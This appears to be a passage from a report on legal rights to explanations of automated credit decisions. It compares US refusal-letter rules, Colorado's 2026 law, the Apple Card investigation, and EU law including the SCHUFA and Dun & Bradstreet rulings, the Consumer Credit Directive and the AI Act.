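An applicant can enforce the right in court. The 1976 amendments allowed individuals to claim their actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. They capped punitive damages in class actions at $500,000 or 1 per cent of the lender's net worth, whichever was less. They also made clear that a court could order a lender to reveal its standards for granting credit, so an applicant who sues may learn far more than the refusal letter contained. In Bovens's terms, the court is a forum that can question the lender and impose consequences, although few people would go to court over one refused loan.

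### Why Congress required reasons

In its findings for the 1974 Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code, Congress said lenders should make credit available "with fairness, impartiality, and without discrimination" by sex or marital status. It expected that ending such discrimination, along with informed use of credit, would make the economy more stable and strengthen competition among lenders. Congress did not mention reasons for refusals in the findings.

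The requirement that lenders give reasons for refusing credit came from the Senate's bill to amend the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The House bill had no such requirement, according to the conference report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the White House file on the legislation. The negotiators who merged the two bills kept the Senate's provision and added that the reasons must be specific. The Senate committee had said that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain refusals, and that applicants would learn where their credit was weak and be able to correct a lender's mistakes.

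The White House file also contains a memo supporting the bill from the consumer affairs office of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The office argued that lenders who had to explain their standards would have an incentive to use only relevant ones. It added that people could make better use of their existing right to see their credit files if they knew why a lender had refused them. Critics in Congress had objected to the cost of written notices. The office replied that nearly all the lenders concerned already had to notify people they refused because of a credit report, so the additional cost would be negligible.

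The two purposes require different information. To deter discrimination, the lender has to state its true reasons, even if only briefly. To improve their credit, the applicant needs to know how much each item matters and what would be enough for approval. A letter that lists "income" and "use of available credit" does more to deter discrimination than to help the applicant improve their credit.

### Two lawful ways to rank the reasons

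A lender that may use hundreds of features has to decide which were the principal reasons for a refusal. The official commentary describes two acceptable methods but does not require either. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The bureau also accepts any method with substantially similar results.

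Suppose the invented lender's applicants who just passed have, on average, an income of 32 thousand, credit use of 50 per cent and no missed payments, which gives an average score of 589. Its applicants as a whole have, on average, an income of 45 thousand, credit use of 30 per cent and half a missed payment, which gives an average score of 625. The table compares the applicant with both groups.

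| Item | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +60 | +64 | 4 | +90 | 30 |
| Available credit used | −90 | −75 | 15 | −45 | 45 |
| Missed payments | −40 | 0 | 40 | −20 | 20 |
| Score, including the starting 600 | 530 | 589 | 59 | 625 | 95 |

The main reason for the refusal depends on which applicants are used for comparison, even though the applicant, the scorecard and the decision stay the same. When the applicant is compared with those who just passed, the missed payment is the main reason and income hardly matters. If the comparison is with all applicants, credit use matters most, followed by income and then the missed payment.

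The invented lender could avoid the problem by listing all three items. But if it listed only two, the second method would leave out the missed payment. If that payment belonged to another customer with a similar name, the applicant would not learn that there was an error to dispute. The first method would put the missed payment at the top of the letter. However, an applicant who really had missed the payment could do nothing about it, and would have scored only 570 points without it. Removing the main reason for a refusal therefore would not always change the decision.

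Reasons chosen by either method also depend on who else applies. If the average income of all applicants rose from 45 to 55 thousand while the applicant's own details stayed the same, the shortfall on income would grow from 30 to 50 points, and income would replace credit use as the main reason.

Both rankings are accurate. The first compares the applicant with people who narrowly succeeded, and the second with the lender's usual applicant. The first seems more useful to someone who wants to know why they were refused. But lenders may use either, so two lenders with identical scorecards could lawfully give the same person different main reasons.

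### Credit reports and mistaken records

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants find errors in the data. It governs credit bureaus, which collect people's borrowing records and sell reports on them. A lender that relies on information from outside the application and its own files must disclose this. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the bureau that supplied the report. If it used a credit score, it may have to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent enquiries about the person.

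Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the two Acts have different purposes. The equal credit notice is meant to make the lender's decision transparent, while the credit report notice directs the applicant to the data behind the decision. Lenders often send both in one letter, but according to the commentary, one cannot replace the other. If a lender refused a loan because the credit report showed overdue debts, it must give those debts as the reason, not just state that a credit report contributed to the refusal.

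Listing the factors that lowered a credit score is not enough either. Suppose the invented lender bought a credit score from a bureau, and the main factor that lowered it was a large number of recent enquiries, which the lender's own scorecard does not count. An applicant who received only the bureau's list might stop applying for credit for a few months, and the lender would still refuse them because of credit use.

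The two notices work best together. An applicant would learn from the equal credit notice that a missed payment counted against them, and from the credit report notice which bureau to contact if they had never missed one. The consumer affairs office predicted this benefit in 1976, but it depends on the lender naming the missed payment, which the lender's ranking method may prevent.

### Models too complex to explain

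The two methods in the commentary assume that each factor has its own points. That is true of a scorecard, but not of a learned model in which the effect of credit use depends on how many accounts the applicant has. Before the lender can rank its reasons, it has to divide these joint effects between features, using a method such as Shapley values.

The CFPB addressed these models in Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022. The American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* summarises the guidance as requiring lenders that rely on "complex algorithms" to still give applicants specific reasons. The bureau rejected the excuse that a model was too complicated or opaque for the lender to understand. It also warned lenders that used post-hoc explanations to check that these were accurate, and noted that this might not be possible with less interpretable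 models.

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit. In Circular 2023-03, published in September 2023, the bureau told lenders not to pick the closest reason on the form if it did not accurately describe their actual reason. If a lender reduced someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, for instance, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of business or the goods bought.

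The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal could not change the Act, which still entitles applicants to specific reasons and has no exception for complicated models. The commentary in force since July 2026 still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors a lender considered or scored. On a plain reading, a lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone is breaking the law. The withdrawal did remove the bureau's own statement of how the rules apply to opaque models, and a sign that the bureau would enforce them that way.

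Enforcement matters because applicants cannot check whether the reasons they receive are accurate. Anyone with the scorecard and the averages could check the rankings in the table above, but an applicant who receives four reasons from a learned model sees neither the model nor the method that chose them. A plausible but wrong post-hoc explanation would look the same to the applicant as a faithful one. Only someone with access to the model, such as a regulator or an expert in a court case, could tell them apart.

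### Colorado's additional rights

Federal law gives applicants reasons and a way to correct their credit reports, but it does not entitle them to have a person reconsider the decision. On 12 May 2026, Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 26-189, which adds a similar right. The law is due to take effect for decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, noted that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

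The law covers technology that processes personal data to help make important decisions about individuals, including decisions on financial and lending services, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the official summary, describes what people can demand:

- They will receive certain disclosures after an adverse outcome. The state's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 to clarify what these should contain.
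- They can request the personal data that the system used and have factual errors corrected.
- They can request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of the decision.

The law would help an applicant whose file contained another customer's missed payment, because they could ask for the system's own data to be corrected as well as the credit bureau's. The correction alone would not get the loan approved, but the applicant could then ask a person to reconsider. A reviewer could also consider something the scorecard ignores, such as a stay in hospital. The law does not guarantee a different result. Much will depend on what counts as "meaningful" review, because a reviewer who only checked the score against the threshold would refuse the loan again.

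The law directs only the attorney general to enforce it, and it treats violations as deceptive trade practices. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem before taking action.

Senate Bill 26-189 replaces a 2024 Colorado Act that, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination and required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to reduce that risk. The replacement concentrates on transparency, documentation and the rights of individuals. The Apple Card complaints give some reason to doubt that explanations and individual review prevent discrimination, so the change may have weakened Colorado's protection against it.

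### The Apple Card complaints

Apple launched a credit card in the United States in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the lending decisions. That November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was twenty times that of his wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson. The couple filed joint tax returns, and her credit score was higher than his. He wrote that customer service staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. The bank then raised her limit to match his but, by her account, gave no real explanation. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, reported that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets.

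Goldman Sachs replied that it assessed each applicant individually and did not know applicants' sex or marital status when it decided. But a model that does not use sex as an input can still disadvantage women if it uses other inputs that differ between women and men.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in the state, investigated the complaints and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. Its staff reviewed thousands of pages of records, questioned the bank and Apple, and interviewed people who had complained. They also analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the period between the card's launch and the first complaints. The department looked for both deliberate differences in treatment and neutral rules with a disproportionate effect, and found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit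 characteristics generally had similar results.

When the department asked about individual complaints, the bank could identify the reasons for its decisions, which included credit scores, debts, income, credit use and missed payments. Some couples had assumed that people who shared their finances would get the same limit. But if one spouse is only an authorised user of the other's credit card, able to spend on it without being responsible for the debt, lenders may give less weight to that spouse's history on the card than to the account holder's. The department criticised the bank's customer service and found that a lack of transparency had undermined trust in its decisions.

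The bank therefore had reasons it could have given much earlier, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act may not have required it to explain the low initial limits that caused the controversy. Someone who applies for a card without naming an amount, and receives one with a low limit, has not been refused the amount they requested. On this reading, they have no right to an explanation of the limit. If they then apply for a higher limit through the bank's usual procedure and the bank refuses, that is adverse action and the bank must give its reasons.

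An early explanation might have prevented some of the suspicion. If the bank had told a woman that her limit was low because most of her cards were in her husband's name, she would have had a possible reason other than a sexist algorithm. But she could not have known from this reason alone whether the algorithm was sexist, because a bank that did discriminate against women could have given some of them the same explanation.

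Poor explanations are also weak evidence of discrimination. In *Sayers v. General Motors Acceptance Corp* (1981), a Black married woman claimed that a lender had discriminated against her by refusing her credit, and the lender answered that she was a poor credit risk. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri found that the lender had broken the Act's notice requirements but had not discriminated against her because of race, sex or marital status. Apple Card's investigators similarly found that the bank had explained its decisions badly but had lent lawfully across a whole portfolio of applicants.

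### What a refusal letter reveals about discrimination

The consumer affairs office's argument about incentives is plausible in simple cases. A loan officer who turns down a woman because of her sex cannot say so in the refusal letter. The officer has to invent another reason, which a court may later find was a pretext. The duty to give reasons makes this kind of discrimination riskier, and may stop lenders from using features they would be embarrassed to disclose.

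But a lender can discriminate and still give a true reason. One example in the commentary is a lender that relaxes its standards for a white applicant but not for a similar minority applicant. The minority applicant's letter might truthfully give income below the lender's standard as the reason. The lender discriminated by making an exception only for the white applicant, which would not normally appear in the letter.

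A scorecard that applies the same rules to everyone can still put one group at a disadvantage. Suppose a woman and a man each have an income of 30,000, owe 1,200 on their cards and have never missed a payment. Card companies have given the woman a combined limit of 2,000 and the man a combined limit of 4,000. She uses 60 per cent of her available credit and scores 570, while he uses 30 per cent and scores 615. The lender approves his loan and refuses hers, correctly giving credit use as the reason. If card companies generally give women lower limits, the scorecard will refuse more women than men with the same debts. This pattern would not be visible in the letters sent to the women, even if every letter gave the reason for refusal accurately.

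Finding the pattern requires statistics, and the result depends on what the analyst compares. If the analyst compares women and men with the same debts and income, the disadvantage appears. If the analyst also holds credit use constant, it disappears, because the lender would also refuse a man who used 60 per cent of his available credit. The New York department's finding concerned women and men with similar credit characteristics, so it is good evidence that the bank did not treat women worse than men with the same records, but much weaker evidence on whether earlier disadvantages had shaped those records.

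Lenders may also lack the data for such a comparison. Regulation B generally bars them from asking applicants about race or sex, although it requires them to ask people who want a loan to buy or refinance their main home. The ban makes it harder for lenders to discriminate deliberately, but it also makes unintended disparities harder to find, because an analyst comparing male and female credit card applicants may have to guess their sex from their first names.

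Even with complete data, analysts have to choose what should be equal. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, describe three common criteria:

- Independence requires the same approval rate in each group.
- Separation requires the same error rates. Among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group, and the same holds among people who would not.
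- Sufficiency requires decisions to be equally reliable. Approved applicants in each group repay at the same rate, as do refused applicants, had they received loans.

In general, a lender cannot meet all three at once. If 80 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another would repay, a lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people. With no errors in either group, it would meet separation and sufficiency, but its approval rates would be 80 and 50 per cent. To approve 65 per cent of each group, it would have to refuse 15 people in the first who would repay and approve 15 in the second who would not. Whether it should do so is a moral question that cannot be answered from the statistics or the letters sent to applicants.

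Explanations can still help once someone has measured a disparity. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use Shapley values to calculate how much each feature contributes to a gap between groups. They tested the method on US census data and found a gap between women and men. In most versions of the method, age and weekly working hours counted against women, while marital status counted against men.

The same kind of analysis takes only subtraction on the scorecard. Suppose female applicants have an average income of 40 thousand, credit use of 45 per cent and 0.3 missed payments, and male applicants have 48 thousand, 33 per cent and 0.4. The women's average score is 600.5 and the men's is 630.5. Income accounts for 16 points of the 30-point gap and credit use for 18, while the women's better payment record reduces the gap by 4. An auditor would know to ask whether credit use predicts repayment equally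 well for women and men. A woman who was refused credit could not have raised that question from her own letter, because it depends on the averages for both groups.

Knowing the source of a gap does not always suggest a good way to close it. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues give the example of a feature that raises acceptance rates for both women and men, but more for men. Reducing its influence would narrow the gap but lower both groups' acceptance rates. If a feature instead helped men and harmed women, reducing its influence would raise women's acceptance rate and lower men's.

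### The end of the effects test

Supporters of the 1976 amendments looked beyond the reasons lenders gave individual applicants. In its report on its bill, also in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file, the House banking committee endorsed the "effects" test from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court employment case. Under that test, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the organisation cannot justify it. The committee said a lender would not break the law merely because a group's share of its loans was smaller than the group's share of the local population. But it did not want its bill to stop people from using population statistics to make an initial case of discrimination.

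The committee used statistics to argue that lenders treated older people unfairly. One bank made its overdraft customers agree to stop writing cheques after 64. But figures from the retailer Montgomery Ward showed that it wrote off 1.11 per cent of balances a year for customers aged 65 and over, against 3.98 per cent for those aged 18 to 24. A letter giving "age" as the reason would have told a pensioner what the bank had done, but the pensioner would have needed figures like these to see that the bank had no good reason to do it.

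Regulation B recognised the effects test from 1977 until 21 July 2026, when a rule the bureau had published on 22 April removed it. Under the new commentary, the Act prohibits neutral practices only if they act as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm people on that basis. The bureau had already changed its own practice. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact, the legal term for such effects, when supervising lenders or enforcing the law, and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

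The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* criticises the rule as a break with 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators. The House committee's report supports the center's view of what at least one part of Congress intended, but it does not have the force of a statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation.

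Under that interpretation, the lender must still tell the woman with 570 points the accurate reason for refusing her loan, which is her credit use. But even if she had evidence that the lender, using the scorecard, refuses far more women than men with the same debts, she would have no claim under the Act unless she could also show that the lender meant to disadvantage women when it chose or applied the feature.

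## The SCHUFA and Dun and Bradstreet rulings and the European right to an explanation

American lenders must give refused applicants the reasons or offer to do so. In the European Union, the applicant with 530 points would generally have to ask, and for years it was unclear what the lender had to tell them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. None of its binding articles mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and scholars disagreed about whether it created one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for the courts of all member states, settled the main question in February 2025.

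### The wording that started the dispute

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests "solely on automated processing" and has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not include an explanation among these minimum safeguards.

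Articles 13 and 14 set out what a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must tell people when it collects data from them or obtains it elsewhere. Article 15 covers what it must tell people who ask for access to their data. For decisions under Article 22, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. In Article 15, this requirement is in paragraph 1(h).

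The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but create no rights by themselves. According to Recital 71, the safeguards for automated decisions should include a right to an explanation of the decision. One example in the recital is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which is what happened to the applicant with 530 points.

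### Three readings of the GDPR

Goodman and Flaxman started the debate in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to an explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's features relate to its predictions, so that people could tell which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority.

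Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision, and looked for the second kind in each part of the law:

- Article 22 lists safeguards and leaves explanation out. The European Parliament had wanted to include it in the binding text, so the omission looked deliberate.
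- Articles 13 and 14 require information around the time when the controller obtains the data. There is usually no decision to explain yet, so the information can only concern the system in general.
- People can use Article 15 after a decision, but it repeats the wording of the other two and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests that it requires the same general information.

They concluded that people had only a limited right to be informed. On this reading, the hypothetical lender could tell the applicant only that it scores people on income, credit use and missed payments.

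Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), found a right to explanation in Articles 13 to 15. They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it should at least enable that person to exercise other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations are as separate as Wachter and colleagues supposed. Their doubt is justified for the scorecard, because a complete description of it is enough to explain each refusal. The distinction matters if the lender's description is vague or if nobody can follow the model.

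### When a credit score counts as the decision

Before ruling on explanations, the CJEU had to decide who makes an automated decision when one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which items it had counted or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

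That last point could have defeated OQ's request. If SCHUFA had made no decision, Article 22 would not apply to it, and it would not have to give anyone information about its logic under Article 15(1)(h). The lender might have to provide that information but generally would not have it, because the agency keeps the formula. An applicant could then be unable to get an explanation from either company.

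The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating how likely someone is to repay, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. For the third condition, it relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. A score therefore counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

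Whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how lenders use it. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, pointed out that the score counted as one because of a factual finding about banks. Suppose the invented lender bought its scores from an agency and refused 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score. The agency would clearly be making decisions. If the lender also considered other information and refused only 60 of the 100, this would be much less clear, and the CJEU gave no percentage. An agency that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore benefits if its customers give its scores less weight, or appear to.

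The judgment also put credit scoring itself at legal risk. The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a credit agency needs one of the three exceptions to calculate decisive scores. The referring court thought that only a section of German data protection law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, but it seriously doubted that this section was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question for the referring court to decide.

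### The refused ten-euro phone contract

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment that had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit ratings.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company challenged the order in court, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It had given her a score and said that it had calculated the score by giving certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the information she received showed very good credit standing, which contradicted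 the reason for the refusal.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, because CK could not understand from its answer how it had arrived at the score. That ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her request to do so on the ground that the company had already said enough. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court now had to determine what exactly the company must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who listed:

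- the personal data that the company had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answer. The Vienna court agreed that she needed a way to check it, reasoning that any company could otherwise satisfy the law with false information.

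### What the company has to explain

The CJEU considered the wording, context and purpose of Article 15(1)(h). Its main purpose is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. Reading the article together with Recital 71, the CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that the safeguards in Article 22 do not mention an explanation, but the CJEU found the right in Article 15, which they had read as only a duty to describe the system.

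The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and easily understood form. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard. A customer could receive the formula on the expert's list and still not know why the operator had refused her. The CJEU also held that a complex process does not release a company from its duty to explain. A lender that uses a learned model with several hundred features must therefore still explain it, and publishing the model would not be enough.

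For credit profiles, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation in which the company told CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed such counterfactual explanations after Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that the GDPR did not require explanations of specific decisions.

The judgment is less clear about how much detail a company must give. In one paragraph, the CJEU wrote that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), added that they must understand how the company used the data. The press release has no legal force, but its wording fits the rest of the judgment better, because a list of data alone would not explain a result.

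Suppose the invented lender told the applicant that it had used income, credit use and missed payments, and that the missed payment and high credit use had counted heavily against the application. Suppose it also said that it would have approved the loan with credit use of 26 per cent. This explanation would probably be enough. A counterfactual explanation alone might not be, because it would tell the applicant nothing about the missed payment, which may belong to another customer. Article 15 also gives the applicant a separate right to a copy of the data, which could reveal such an error.

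An American lender may list "use of available credit" in a refusal letter without explaining how or why it mattered. A European lender must explain more about how it used the figure. If it deducted 20 points because someone applied after midnight, it would have to tell the applicant that the hour had lowered the score. But the CJEU did not require companies to show that their principles are good, so the applicant would have to argue against the midnight rule without knowing the lender's reasons for it.

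The CJEU only partly addressed the Vienna court's worry about false explanations. It required an explanation to be faithful to what was "actually applied", and the company would have to explain why its real assessment of CK differed from the favourable one it had sent her. But the CJEU did not give her a right to the formula or to other people's scores, which the expert thought she needed to check the company's answer. A counterfactual explanation is especially hard to check, because the applicant would have to change their credit use and apply again to test it.

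### Who decides what stays secret

Even a simple counterfactual explanation can reveal part of a formula. If the invented lender says it would have approved the loan with either an income of 55 thousand or credit use of 26⅔ per cent, each change must be worth the missing 50 points, so an extra 25 thousand of income counts as much as a fall of 33⅓ percentage points in credit use. The lender might also tell someone with the same credit use but no missed payments that an income of 35 thousand would have been enough. A missed payment therefore takes an extra 20 thousand of income to offset. With a few such explanations, a competitor could work out every weight on the scorecard relative to the others.

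Austrian law generally resolved this conflict in companies' favour by denying people a right of access if it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit such a general exclusion, because the data protection authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. A company that claims trade secrecy, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Some details may be withheld, but according to the GDPR's recitals, protecting secrets should not mean refusing people all information.

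This procedure resembles the private inspection by public representatives that Lazar accepts where openness would let people game a system. It also lets someone compare an explanation with the real formula, which an applicant cannot do. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls the ruling a first step because consumers still have no direct right to see the weights an agency gives their data.

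The applicant's protection then depends on how well authorities and courts do their work, and the two cases are not very encouraging. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and Vienna's city council thought the company had already told CK enough. Both women could go to court, and the CJEU confirmed in SCHUFA that judges may fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. But OQ had complained in 2018 and was still in court five years later. CK won her first case in 2019, but when the CJEU ruled in 2025 the Vienna court still had to decide what the company must tell her, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

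### Three overlapping rights

EU lawmakers included separate rights to an explanation in the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 and the AI Act of 2024, before the courts had settled the meaning of the GDPR. These two rights and the one under the GDPR differ in what triggers them, what the person learns and who must provide the explanation.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
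|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | An assessment of creditworthiness for consumer credit that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
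| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must explain | The controller, which may be the lender or a credit agency | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
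| Start | May 2018 | 20 November 2026, through national laws | August 2026 on paper, but probably December 2027 in practice |

For ordinary loans, the Consumer Credit Directive gives a right to an explanation in the widest range of cases. If a loan officer at the invented lender considered the 530 points along with other documents and then refused the application, the decision might not be "solely" automated, and the lender could argue that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR did not apply. The directive would still entitle the applicant to an explanation, because the assessment involved automated processing. It would also let the applicant give their view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell refused applicants about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

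The directive places the duty on the lender even if an agency calculated the score. This helps applicants, who know which lender refused them but may never have heard of the agency. It also recreates a problem from the SCHUFA case, because the lender generally does not have the agency's formula. To comply, a lender will have to demand usable explanations from the agency when it buys scores. The agency separately owes the applicant an explanation under the GDPR if its score was decisive.

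The directive does not cover mortgages or, in general, loans above €100,000. If an employee refuses a mortgage after an AI system has produced a low score, the applicant may therefore have no right to an explanation under the directive or Article 15(1)(h). Article 86 of the AI Act could provide that right. It covers AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, though not those that detect financial fraud, and it does not require the decision to be solely automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it would add little for most refused consumers.

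Article 86 may also exclude the simplest systems. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from the data it receives how to produce results, and its recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. If the invented lender's staff chose the weights by hand, its scorecard probably falls outside the Act. A model that learned its weights from past loans is much more likely to be covered. The GDPR and the directive, by contrast, apply to automated processing by any method.

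### Whether Article 86 already applies

Most of the AI Act, including its rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June the member states' governments gave final approval to changes to the Act, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to December 2027 for these uses. It has been in force since July, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

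Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it directly. One could argue that it already applies, because Annex III of the Act, which anyone can read, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and the legislators could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

The argument that Article 86 does not yet have full effect is stronger. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the listed systems get that status from Article 6, which is in one of the postponed sections, section 1 of Chapter III. The list alone does not determine which systems are high-risk, because Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. The postponed sections also include developers' duty to give users the information they need to interpret a system's results. If Article 86 already had full effect, a bank might have to explain an AI system before the developer had any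 duty under the Act to help the bank understand it. Article 86 is therefore better read as having formally applied since August 2026 but giving a refused borrower nothing to enforce until December 2027, though a court could decide otherwise.

### Fines in 2026

Applicants can use these rights only if they know whom to ask. In October 2026, Italy's data protection authority decided a case about an employee of the postal company Poste Italiane who had applied for a loan that Poste offered with Deutsche Bank. The bank refused her and, according to her complaint, entered her existing debts and net income on a platform visible to Poste staff who handled loans. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice*, reports that Poste's privacy notice did not tell applicants that their data went to Deutsche Bank. The authority rejected Poste's argument that "privacy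 fatigue" justified the short notice.

The authority fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026) points out that the authority made no finding that the refusal was automated and did not consider Article 15 or 22. The case still matters for explanations, because an applicant who has heard only of Poste would send her request to a company that did not make the decision. Under the ruling, each company's notice must name the other.

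The Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber for automatically suspending drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low. Drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had not given drivers all the information about the automated decisions that Article 13 requires. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

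The investigation began after a human rights organisation collected complaints from 171 French drivers and passed them to the French authority. A regulator with 171 similar complaints can see a pattern that one driver could not, and it can impose a penalty that a large company will notice. This makes it a much stronger forum, in Bovens's sense, than an individual with a right of access. But the fine was for conduct between 2018 and 2022, so drivers could lose income for years before anyone held Uber accountable.

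Some drivers had obtained results earlier by using their own rights. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes how four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts over suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown any meaningful human involvement. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and it had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. By the same standard, the refusal would still fall under Article 22 if a loan officer simply confirmed the 530 points.

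### Proposals to change Articles 15 and 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Turki reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, tested the proposal on earlier cases about workers' data. They found that two of the changes would have made the Uber drivers' claims harder to win.

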